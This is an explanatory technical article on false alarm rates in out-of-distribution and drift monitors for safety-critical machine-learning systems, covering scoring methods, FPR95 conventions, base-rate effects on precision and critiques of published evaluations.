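# False alarms in out-of-distribution monitors for safety-critical systems

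## What is an out-of-distribution monitor, and what counts as a false alarm?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is a component that raises an alarm when a machine-learning system in use receives data unlike its training data. Engineers propose such monitors for systems whose mistakes can injure people, such as self-driving cars, drones and landing aids for aircraft. A neural network learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples rather than written rules, and its accuracy on scenes unlike those examples is hard to predict. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), adds that networks can be wrong with high confidence, so a network's own confidence is a poor warning of error.

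In-distribution data, or ordinary data, come from the same distribution as the training data. All other data are out-of-distribution (OOD). Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data that a deployed system receives. A monitor can fail by missing a change in the data or by raising a false alarm, which is an alarm on ordinary data.

### One monitor, step by step

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They measured four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how much unpredictable detail the image holds) and the amount of edges. They fitted a curve to the values of each property and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor measures the same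 properties of each new image and rejects the image if any value falls among those extremes.

Most other monitors follow the same steps. A function S scores how unusual the input x is, and the monitor raises an alarm when S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of OOD detectors, gives the rule in this form.

The designer sets the threshold λ on clean data, and that choice largely determines the false alarm rate. If four independent checks each reject 1% of ordinary images, together they reject about 3.9%. Dario and colleagues set their thresholds on the training images. A more careful designer uses a calibration set, which is made up of clean examples kept out of training and used only to set the threshold. A detector may score its training images as less unusual than new ones, and a threshold based on them would then reject too many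 new clean images.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a fallback, which is whatever it does instead of trusting the model. In the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, the usual fallbacks are a simpler controller, a handover to a human driver and an emergency stop, and each has drawbacks. A handover is dangerous when the driver has only a second to react, and braking hard on a motorway can itself cause an accident. Some faults allow a milder fallback, such as switching to a backup sensor, or using the broader label "vehicle" instead of "car" when the model cannot tell a car from a truck.

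### What the score measures

The oldest and cheapest kind of score is softmax confidence. A classifier produces one raw number fᵢ(x) for each class i, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

Sᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

The largest Sᵢ is the confidence, and a low value triggers the alarm. T, the temperature, is normally 1. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tried values of T up to 1,000 and also changed each image slightly to raise the confidence. This change tends to raise the confidence more for ordinary images than for OOD ones, which separates the two groups of scores. Their method, ODIN, is still a common baseline. The weakness of all methods that use softmax confidence is that softmax only rescales numbers, and nothing makes the result a true probability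 of being right.

Reconstruction error needs a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress ordinary inputs and rebuild them. The score is the squared difference between the input and its rebuilt copy. The designer hopes the autoencoder will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, but Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew warn in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) that a powerful autoencoder sometimes rebuilds them well.

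Distance scores treat an input as a point in space. The coordinates are usually features, the numbers that a late layer of the network produces for that input. The designer computes the mean μ of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance d of a new point x from the training data is then given by

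d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For uncorrelated features, this is the sum of squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations, so a feature three standard deviations from its mean adds 9. The formula also accounts for correlations. A height of 1.95 metres is unremarkable and so is a weight of 50 kilograms, but an adult with both is unusual, and the Mahalanobis distance reflects that where separate checks on height and weight would not. For this to work, Σ has to be accurate, and the training points should form a roughly elliptical cloud.

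The simplest monitors are range checks, such as the four-property runway monitor. Other range checks use neuron values. The designer records the values that a layer takes on training images and draws a box around each cluster, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new input's values fall outside every box.

Researchers have proposed many out-of-distribution detectors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 of them on eight image classifiers. A detector related to the Mahalanobis distance came first on six of the eight, but in the two cases the paper reports, it led the runner-up by less than three percentage points.

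### Single inputs and batches

All of these scores can judge one input at a time, but some changes do not show in any single input. Suppose dirt slowly builds up on a camera lens, and average brightness falls from the middle of the normal range to its lower end. Every frame still passes the brightness check, yet a thousand recent frames are clearly darker as a group than a thousand from last year. Mittag and colleagues give a clearer example from a simulated lunar lander, where they replaced each sensor reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. Each old reading is normal on its own, so a monitor that checks readings one by one cannot detect the change.

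A drift monitor compares a batch of recent data with a reference sample. One measure it can use is the maximum mean discrepancy, which Liang and colleagues used to tell how far apart two image datasets were. It adds the average similarity between pairs within the first sample to the same average for the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between pairs made of one item from each sample. If both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero.

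Another method, the cumulative sum, works on a stream. At each step t it updates a running total

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

where eₜ is some measured error, ν its average on clean data and k a small allowance for noise. Say ν is 1.0, k is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5. One bad reading of 2.0 adds 0.5 to the total, which drains away again at the next normal reading. If the error stays at 2.0, the total reaches 5 after ten steps and the alarm goes off.

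This method did badly in the lunar lander test, although in theory it suits slow drift. Its average AUROC across nine kinds of fault was 0.495. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Depending on what the monitor evaluates, a false alarm rate can be the share of ordinary frames, batches, or whole episodes such as flights that trigger an alarm. If one frame in an ordinary 500-frame flight triggers an alarm, that is 0.2% of the frames, but the whole flight counts as a false alarm when the rate is measured per flight.

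### Three different targets

"Unusual" can mean several things, and Dario and colleagues separate three of them.

A system can leave its operational design domain, the conditions its makers specified for it. For the runway network, these include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a roll angle within 10 degrees either way, clear daylight and a fully visible runway. A monitor can check position and roll from navigation sensors without using the image.

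An input can also lie outside the training distribution, which is what OOD monitors in the strict sense are meant to detect. The training data and the specification can differ. When the team checked its 12,212 training images against the position and angle limits, only 7,868 (64%) met the specification, and it discarded the rest before training.

Finally, an input can be out of model scope, meaning that the particular model gets it wrong. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) trained a small image classifier that was right on 79% of test images from its own dataset. The other 21% were out of model scope even though they were ordinary data. Conversely, a model can be right about a foggy image even if its training data contained no fog.

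Under this scheme, softmax confidence, feature distances and neuron checks are out-of-model-scope monitors because they use the model's own signals, though most papers call them OOD detectors. An unusual value in those signals may come from an unusual input or from the model mishandling a normal one.

Researchers also choose where "ordinary" ends. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution if "dog" is one of the classifier's classes, while Dario and colleagues treat blur, fog and sensor noise as OOD. An alarm on that photograph is therefore a false alarm in the first study and a correct detection in the second. If "ordinary" means "from the training distribution" and the training set contained no such blur, the photograph is OOD. If the classifier still labels it "dog", the alarm is a nuisance alarm, because the data are unusual but the model handles them correctly.

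Test data treated as in-distribution may include out-of-distribution examples. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that 655 images in the validation set of ImageNet-1k, the standard reference for ordinary images, show none of the dataset's 1,000 classes. Any benchmark that treats the whole set as in-distribution counts an alarm on one of those images as a false alarm.

### Counting alarms

The table gives invented counts for 1,000 images, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are OOD.

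| Input | Model's answer | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Right | 36 (false alarm) | 774 |
| Ordinary | Wrong | 9 (false alarm that catches an error) | 81 (missed error) |
| OOD | Right | 24 (nuisance alarm) | 16 (missed drift) |
| OOD | Wrong | 48 (justified alarm) | 12 (missed drift and missed error) |

The false alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5% per frame. A missed detection occurs when the monitor raises no alarm for a condition it is meant to detect, so the number of misses depends on the condition chosen. The monitor missed 28 of the 100 OOD images and 93 of the model's 150 errors. Alarm precision, the share of alarms that are justified, also depends on this choice. Of 117 alarms, 72 (62%) were on OOD images and 57 (49%) were on wrong answers. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is present, which is 10% for OOD images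 here.

Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures that start from the model's errors. In the simplified form that Dario and colleagues use, each is a share of all n cases:

- Safety gain = (model wrong, alarm) / n = 57/1,000 = 0.057
- Residual hazard = (model wrong, no alarm) / n = 93/1,000 = 0.093
- Availability cost = (model right, alarm) / n = 60/1,000 = 0.060

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate of the model without a monitor, which is 0.15 here. Availability cost is the measure closest to false alarms, but its 60 cases include 24 nuisance alarms as well as 36 false alarms, and it leaves out the 9 false alarms that happened to catch an error. Readers therefore cannot work out from a published availability cost of 0.06 how often the monitor rejects ordinary data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures for a driving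 monitor.

As originally defined, the measures compare whole futures instead of single answers. Safety gain is the average improvement in safety when the monitor is on, residual hazard is the average shortfall from a perfect model, and availability cost is the average loss of progress on the mission. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars and any alarm stops the car permanently. The monitor prevented half of the accidents. Its availability cost was 0.065 when counted frame by frame against the pedestrian detector's errors, but 0.800 when counted by lost driving time, because a single early alarm loses every frame after it.

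### A warning about FPR95

Papers on OOD detection seldom report a false alarm rate outright. They usually report FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". In many papers this is a rate of missed detections, though a newcomer will naturally read it as the rate of false alarms. Liang and colleagues, for example, call ordinary images the positives, so a "true positive" is an ordinary image that the detector accepts and a "false positive" is an OOD image that it accepts. FPR95 is then the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. That threshold rejects the other 5% of ordinary images, so the false alarm rate is fixed at 5%.

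ODIN reduced FPR95, the share of OOD images a detector accepts when it flags 5% of ordinary images, from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of datasets. The false alarm rate stayed at 5%. On the benchmark by Rozumnyi and colleagues, which follows the same convention, every combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 of at least 51%.

Other papers reverse the definition. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) noted the mismatch and found that some papers never state which class they call positive. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ordinary data as positive, while its successor, OpenOOD v1.5, treats OOD data as positive. *OOD-RL-Bench* and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also report the share of ordinary cases that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of the abnormal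 ones. That figure is a real false alarm rate, but nobody could set its threshold in advance without samples of the abnormal data.

Fixing the false alarm rate at 5% is practical because it needs only clean data, but the resulting detection rate varies widely. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that ODIN, at that setting, missed 4.3% of the images from one OOD dataset, 11.4% from another and 50.9% from a third.

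*ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents an image dataset for OOD research, argues for using FPR99 in safety-critical work. FPR99 lowers the built-in false alarm rate from 5% at the 95% setting to 1%, but it also lets more OOD inputs through. In a test on almonds, the detector with the best average results already accepted 93.4% of rye flakes, which were OOD, at the 95% setting.

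## Why does a low false alarm rate still produce mostly false alarms?

The usual FPR95 test fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, meaning that 5% of ordinary inputs trigger an alarm, but an operator sees only the alarms. To work out how many of those alarms are false and how often they occur, a designer also needs to know how rare hazards are, how many inputs the monitor checks and how many tests it runs on them.

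### Rare hazards

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hazardous, meaning it has the condition the monitor should detect, and the rest are ordinary. The monitor detects 95% of hazardous inputs and raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are hazardous, and 95 of these trigger an alarm. The monitor also raises an alarm on 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are justified, an alarm precision of 1.9%.

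Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let π be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. An input is hazardous and triggers an alarm with probability πD. It is ordinary and triggers an alarm with probability (1 − π)F. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives the precision:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Precision is 50% when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires F = πD/(1 − π) = 0.00095/0.999, or about 0.1%. The monitor would have to raise one-fiftieth as many false alarms as before and still detect 95% of hazards.

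The table shows the precision of a monitor with 95% detection at other base rates and false alarm rates.

| Base rate | F = 5% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

When hazards become ten times rarer, the false alarm rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. Detecting more hazards barely raises precision. In the 1-in-1,000 example, catching every hazard would raise it only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 3.7%.

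Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detectors, programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 comes from a break-in. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate must be 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then.

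Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, and those that looked for unusual behaviour, as OOD monitors do, were among the worst. Axelsson acknowledged that the number of break-ins was an assumption, so the exact requirement is debatable. It still makes sense to compare the number of false alarms with the expected number of real events rather than with the number of inputs.

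By the same arithmetic, an input that triggers no alarm is very likely to be safe. In the 1-in-1,000 example, only five of the 94,910 such inputs are hazardous, about 1 in 19,000. An alarm raises the probability of a hazard from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 54. That is useful if the response causes little disruption, such as saving the image for later review, but it is a poor reason to brake hard on a motorway.

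Published precision figures often look much better than this because hazards make up a large share of researchers' test sets. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector of failures by AI agents had a precision of 0.97 to 0.99, but 144 of the 165 test runs were failures. With the alarm threshold set to give a 10% false alarm rate, the detector caught 63% of failures. By the paper's calculation, its precision in use would then be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

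Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They built a monitor that predicts whether a self-driving car's planned path will hit another road user within three seconds. It isn't an OOD monitor, but the base rate affects its precision in the same way. With the threshold set to catch half of the collisions, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 95.0% in a simulator where 50.4% of the samples were collisions. It was 63.1% on real recordings with the same driving software, where 7% to 8% of the samples were collisions.

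The lower base rate explains nearly all of the drop in precision. Putting it into the formula with the simulator's detection and false alarm rates gives a predicted precision of 60% to 62%. The monitor told the two groups apart at least as well on the recordings as in the simulator, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.87.

The 2026 paper *Prevalence Determines Precision* treats the detection rate and the false alarm rate as properties of a detector that carry over to a new setting, and precision as a property of the setting. Even the false alarm rate carries over only if ordinary data in the new setting resemble ordinary data in the test.

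The rule also affects which detector to choose, because at a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio D/F, which is 19 in the 1-in-1,000 example. In *HALLMARK* (2026), language models checked whether the references in scientific papers were real. If 2% of references are fake, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine, a precision of 4.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more fakes but raised far fewer false alarms, so its precision would be 9.3%.

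A ratio of 19 is optimistic for a hard perception task. In *TRIM* (2026), the best monitor of a 3D object detector had a false alarm rate of 23.9% when it caught half of the cases it was meant to catch, and 75.9% when it caught 95%. With 1 hazard in 1,000 inputs, the second setting would give a precision of 0.13%, compared with 0.1% for picking inputs at random.

### Thousands of frames an hour

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If nearly all of them are ordinary, a false alarm rate of 5% per frame means about 5,400 false alarms an hour. At 0.1%, the rate that gave 50% precision above, there would still be about 108. To raise only one false alarm an hour, the monitor needs a rate of about 1 in 100,000 frames, which is also Axelsson's figure for the imaginary computer network.

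The alarms average 5,400 an hour, or one every two-thirds of a second, but they come in bursts. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves less than half a metre between frames, so neighbouring frames show almost the same scene and get almost the same score. If low sun pushes one frame's score over the threshold, it will probably do the same to the next few hundred, until the car turns a corner. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) describes this as a general problem for robots, because machine-learning theory usually assumes that test inputs are independent, and a robot's inputs over one episode are not.

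Because false alarms come in bursts, the rate per frame doesn't determine the rate per trip. At a rate of 5% per frame, every 20-minute trip of 36,000 frames would have around 1,800 false alarms if frames were independent. If the alarms instead filled one trip in 20 from start to finish, the other 19 trips would have none. The rate per trip would be 100% in the first case and 5% in the second. A real monitor will usually fall between these extremes, and the only way to find out where is to count the trips that have false alarms.

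Counting only the trips with a false alarm also doesn't show how many false alarms each trip had. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tested whether AI models that watch a video can warn of danger in time. Claude Opus 4.7 gave false warnings on 81.9% of ordinary driving clips and averaged 38.9 false warnings per clip.

Xiong and colleagues counted false alarms by event, a unit longer than a frame but shorter than a trip. Each run of consecutive alarms was one event, and it was false if no collision was due during the run or in the three seconds after it. They then set the threshold to allow a fixed number of false events per minute. With one false event every two minutes, their better monitor caught between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the driving software. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%.

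No car maker could sell a car that raises a false alarm every two minutes. Xiong and colleagues mention one false alarm an hour as a more relevant target, but note that they could not measure a rate that low because their validation data cover only 50 minutes of driving. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in those 50 minutes, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6 an hour (the upper 95% confidence limit, if false alarms occur independently).

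Readers can easily miss a small sample when a paper gives only a rate. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports 0.341 false triggers per minute of ordinary driving for a system that predicts conflicts between road users. The test lasted 5.86 minutes, so the figure comes from two triggers. With so few events, the result is compatible with rates from about 2.5 to 74 false triggers an hour.

The false alarm rate also depends on how often the system checks. That test used two checks a second, while other tests of the same system used ten. The system smooths its score over successive checks, so at two a second a brief disturbance is less likely to push the score to the threshold. For this reason, according to the paper, the per-minute rates should not be compared directly.

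Longer units can also make a bad monitor look good. *EvoEye* (2026) compared driving monitors on whole scenarios and on single frames. Under the most lenient rule, one alarm anywhere in a scenario that contained a safety violation counted as a detection. One of the older monitors got credit for detecting 3 of 25 violations this way, although all its alarms were on safe frames and its detection rate on single frames was zero. A per-episode evaluation should therefore also check that the alarm came at the right time.

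### Many tests every day

A drift monitor that checks one batch a day makes far fewer checks than a camera monitor, but it often tests each feature (one measured quantity, such as a customer's age) separately. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05, so its false alarm rate is 5% per batch.

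If a monitor runs K independent tests at level α, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ (Ba, 2026, *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*). For 20 features tested daily at the 5% level, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the monitor would raise a false alarm on about 19 days of a 30-day month. If all 20 features always rose and fell together, the 20 tests would amount to one, and the monitor would raise a false alarm on 5% of days. Real features are usually partly correlated, so the rate usually falls between 5% and 64%.

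The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 features is then tested at 5%/20 = 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent.

A stricter significance level makes the test less sensitive to real drift. Suppose a drift shifts one feature's test statistic by three standard errors on average. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm beyond 1.96 standard errors and detects this drift 85% of the time. At the 0.25% level, the cut-off rises to 3.02 standard errors and detection falls to 49%.

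Even after correcting for the number of features, a false alarm rate of 5% per day produces about 18 days with false alarms in a year of clean data. A designer could also divide the 5% by the number of days, but only if the monitor has a planned end date. Sequential tests, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), instead limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole episode, however often the monitor checks.

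*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) was an early attempt to judge drift detectors by their false alarms as well as by the drifts they catch. It compared detectors that watch the model's error rate, which requires knowing the right answers soon after the model gives its own, with detectors that compare only the input data. On artificial data with a sudden drift, an error-rate detector called ADWIN found every drift and raised no false alarms. When the drift was spread over 10,000 examples or more, error-rate detectors raised false alarms on up to 100% of drift-free batches.

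The detectors did worse on real data. On records of flight delays, ADWIN combined with one classifier flagged half of the drift-free batches, and every other detector that found the drift also flagged every drift-free batch. The paper concludes that the detectors are "not fully reliable" as alarms.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages are very coarse because the flight data had only two drift-free batches, a Wednesday and a Thursday. The false alarm rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The reference data came from the Monday and Tuesday before, and midweek flights may really have been a little different.

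Four years later, Singh (2026) reported a more systematic test in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on Adult Income, a public table of about 30,000 people with 14 features. Each day the monitor compared a random batch of 50 to 500 people with a fixed reference sample. In the first experiment, the batches came from the same distribution as the reference, so every alarm was false. In the second, Singh gradually raised everyone's age by 5 to 20 years over ten days. Singh ran each setting five times with different random numbers.

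The study covered five detectors:

- The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of one feature at a time.
- The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once.
- The least-squares density difference (LSDD) also works on all features at once, by estimating the difference between the two distributions.
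- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the new batch from the reference, and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds too well.

The table shows the average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm, for several batch sizes. The last two columns show the share of drift days with an alarm, for batches of 200.

| Detector | 50 people | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | Detected, 5-year shift | Detected, 20-year shift |
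|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0% | 46% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |

KS did best overall. MMD raised few false alarms, but it also detected none of the shifts, so with these settings it was useless.

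The PSI results are striking because banks and other companies use this measure widely. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of the reference and the new batch in bin j, then

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

Singh used ten bins and the common alarm threshold of 0.2. PSI is above zero even on unchanged data, because a random batch never matches the reference exactly. Ba, building on work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, gives the distribution of PSI when nothing has changed. With ten bins and a large reference sample, PSI averages about 9/m for a batch of m people. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50, almost at the threshold, and 0.045 for a batch of 200. The false alarm rate at a fixed threshold therefore depends on the batch size.

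This theory does not explain all of Singh's false alarms. If an alarm on any of 14 independent features counts, the theory predicts about 30 days with a false alarm at a batch size of 50, which matches Singh's result. But it predicts only 7 days at a batch size of 100 and almost none at 150, where Singh found 29 and 12. Rare values are probably one cause of the extra alarms. A batch of 100 people may contain nobody from a small category, which makes the logarithm infinite, or very large if the software replaces the zero with a tiny number.

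Larger batches fix the problem but take longer to collect. A system that sees 50 new cases a day needs four days to fill a batch of 200.

A small reference sample also causes extra false alarms. Ba simulated a PSI test with five categories and a reference sample no larger than the batch. A formula that treated the reference as exact gave a false alarm rate of about 32% per test instead of the intended 5%.

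Singh also tested the Bonferroni correction on KS, MMD and LSDD. The false alarm counts with and without the correction are identical for all three detectors at every batch size, which does not support Singh's claim that it greatly reduced false alarms. Singh also writes that the correction made the detectors less sensitive, but lists no detection rates with it. The corrected significance level for 14 features should be 0.05/14, or 0.0036, not the 0.007 Singh gives.

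Singh's "standard" KS results were probably already corrected for multiple testing. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 15 days out of 30, but Singh's supposedly uncorrected test did so on fewer than one. Singh used Seldon's alibi-detect software library. According to Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* page, the library tests each feature separately and then combines the results with a correction, which is Bonferroni by default in the source code. If so, the 30% detection of a five-year shift already includes the loss of sensitivity from the correction. MMD and LSDD each test all features together, so they have no separate feature tests to correct for.

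## How often do monitors raise false alarms on ordinary data?

Published false alarm rates on ordinary data range from zero to well over half. Much of the spread comes from differences in how closely the test data resembled the data used to set the threshold and in what each study counted as a false alarm.

### A runway detector with three monitors

Dario and colleagues tested their runway network on 2,212 ordinary images, all synthetic views of 79 runways that do not appear in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images by a strict standard, which counted an answer as wrong if the network drew an extra box or if the overlap between its box and the true runway was less than 70% of the area the two covered together.

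Three monitors checked the images. The first compared the aircraft's position and angles with the specified limits. The second, the OOD monitor, was the simple check of four image properties, such as brightness. The third checked whether neuron values from the network's last layer before its output fell inside boxes built only from correct detections on the training data.

The study reports each monitor's safety gain and availability cost. Their sum is the share of images the monitor rejected, and safety gain divided by that sum is the share of rejections that caught a model error. The table gives both shares, along with the percentages of the network's errors and of its correct answers that each monitor rejected.

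| Monitor | Images rejected | Rejections that caught an error | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 20.5% | 22% | 23% | 20% |
| OOD (image properties) | 19.1% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Model internals | 10.6% | 38% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 48% | 39% |

The network was wrong on 20.2% of images, so it would also be wrong on about 20% of images rejected at random. It was wrong on 21% of the images the OOD monitor rejected. The monitor rejected about 420 images and caught 91 errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 85, a difference that chance could easily produce.

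The monitor of model internals caught as many errors as the OOD monitor while rejecting little more than half as many images, but more than six in ten of its alarms were still on correct answers. With all three monitors running, the system caught about half of the errors and rejected two-fifths of its images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for use in a safety-critical system.

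Not all of these rejections were strictly false alarms, because the team left some unusual images in the ordinary test set, including views from outside the specified limits. Excluding those views changes the OOD monitor's rejection rate little. The limits check alone rejected 20.5% of images. Adding the OOD monitor raised this by 14.4 percentage points to 34.9%, which means the monitor rejected 18% of the images inside the limits. The network was wrong on 19% of those rejected images, compared with 20% of all images inside the limits, so here the monitor did no better than chance at finding the network's errors.

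The OOD monitor's rejection rate is far above the 4% or so that four checks would produce if each rejected 1% of images. Unfamiliar runways are a likely reason, since the training images show only 22 runways, and a runway in a desert or beside the sea can have unusual colours even in good weather.

The four image properties come from a drone project at the German Aerospace Center. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests in which a drone stood in for an air taxi and a network looked for people on the landing site. The team kept the drone in a small area of one airfield, partly because the background there is uniform. Ordinary images vary much less there than across 79 runways.

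Dario and colleagues also corrupted the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. Many of the alarms on these OOD images were nuisance alarms. With the mildest noise, the OOD monitor rejected 99.8% of images, although the network was right on 68% of them. With mild or medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor rejected 19% to 20% of images, about the same as on clean images, while the network's error rate rose to 27% with mild blur and 39% with medium blur.

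The monitor of model internals was the most precise of the three on clean images but did badly on corrupted ones, a weakness that a comparison on clean data alone would have missed. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and this monitor rejected only 13%.

### Earlier tests on simulated roads and image classifiers

Some older studies report rates much closer to their targets. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) tested the monitor SelfOracle on three driving networks in a simulator. SelfOracle averages an autoencoder's reconstruction error over recent frames so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm.

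To set the threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors from ordinary driving. If F(x) is the share of the fitted distribution below x and ε is the false alarm rate the designer will accept, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

For ε = 5%, this is the value that only 5% of the fitted distribution exceeds.

The evaluation covered 72 simulated drives, nine of them in the same conditions as the training data. The team cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each, and counted an alarm as false if the car did not crash or leave the road soon after the window. On ordinary drives, the best-known version, which uses a variational autoencoder, had a false alarm rate of 4.6% per window at the 5% setting and 0.2% at the 1% setting.

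Those figures are good, but the test was easy because the ordinary drives used the same three tracks and the same weather as the training drives. The team also counted only the first of any consecutive false alarms, reasoning that the car would already be responding. At 1,200 windows an hour, 4.6% is still roughly 55 false alarms an hour, and 0.2% is two or three.

When the team added rain, snow, fog or darkness, the false alarm rates on windows with no crash ahead rose to 11.9% and 5.2%. Many of these were nuisance alarms, since the weather was new to the monitor but the car drove safely through it.

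The monitor predicted 77% of crashes and road departures at the 5% setting and 56% at the 1% setting. The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% for the 77% figure, but its results section gives 4.6%. Another version, which predicted each image from the ones before it, raised no false alarms on ordinary drives at either setting, but it predicted only about 10% of crashes and road departures at the 5% setting and fewer than 4% at the 1% setting.

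Hussain, Ali and Jang (2021), in *DeepGuard*, built a similar monitor and tested it in the same simulator with a 5% target. False alarm rates ranged from 4.7% to 14.7% across three kinds of autoencoder and three driving networks. These rates were measured on tracks with added bad weather, so they are weak evidence about ordinary driving and should be compared with SelfOracle's 11.9%. The versions with the fewest false alarms again predicted the fewest dangerous events. A plain deep autoencoder had false alarm rates of 4.7% to 7.0% and predicted 60% to 71% of the events, while a variational autoencoder had rates of 9.9% to 14.7% and predicted 80% to 94%.

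Tests on image classifiers gave far worse results. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compared three monitors on 79 test sets. One used reconstruction error, one drew boxes around neuron values, and the third was ODIN. In three of the test sets, the OOD images showed classes the classifier had never learned, such as Belgian road signs for a classifier trained on German ones. The published false alarm rates for those three sets ranged from 50% to 100% per image.

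At least one of these figures is probably mislabelled. In the test that mixed German road signs with photographs of animals and vehicles, ODIN supposedly flagged 98% of the OOD images and all of the ordinary ones. A monitor that flags nearly everything has an alarm precision close to the share of OOD images in the test, which the other two monitors' results imply was about 80%. Yet the paper reports a precision of 17% for ODIN. If someone had swapped the two classes in calculating that row, the numbers would roughly fit, and ODIN's false alarm rate would be about 2% instead of 100%.

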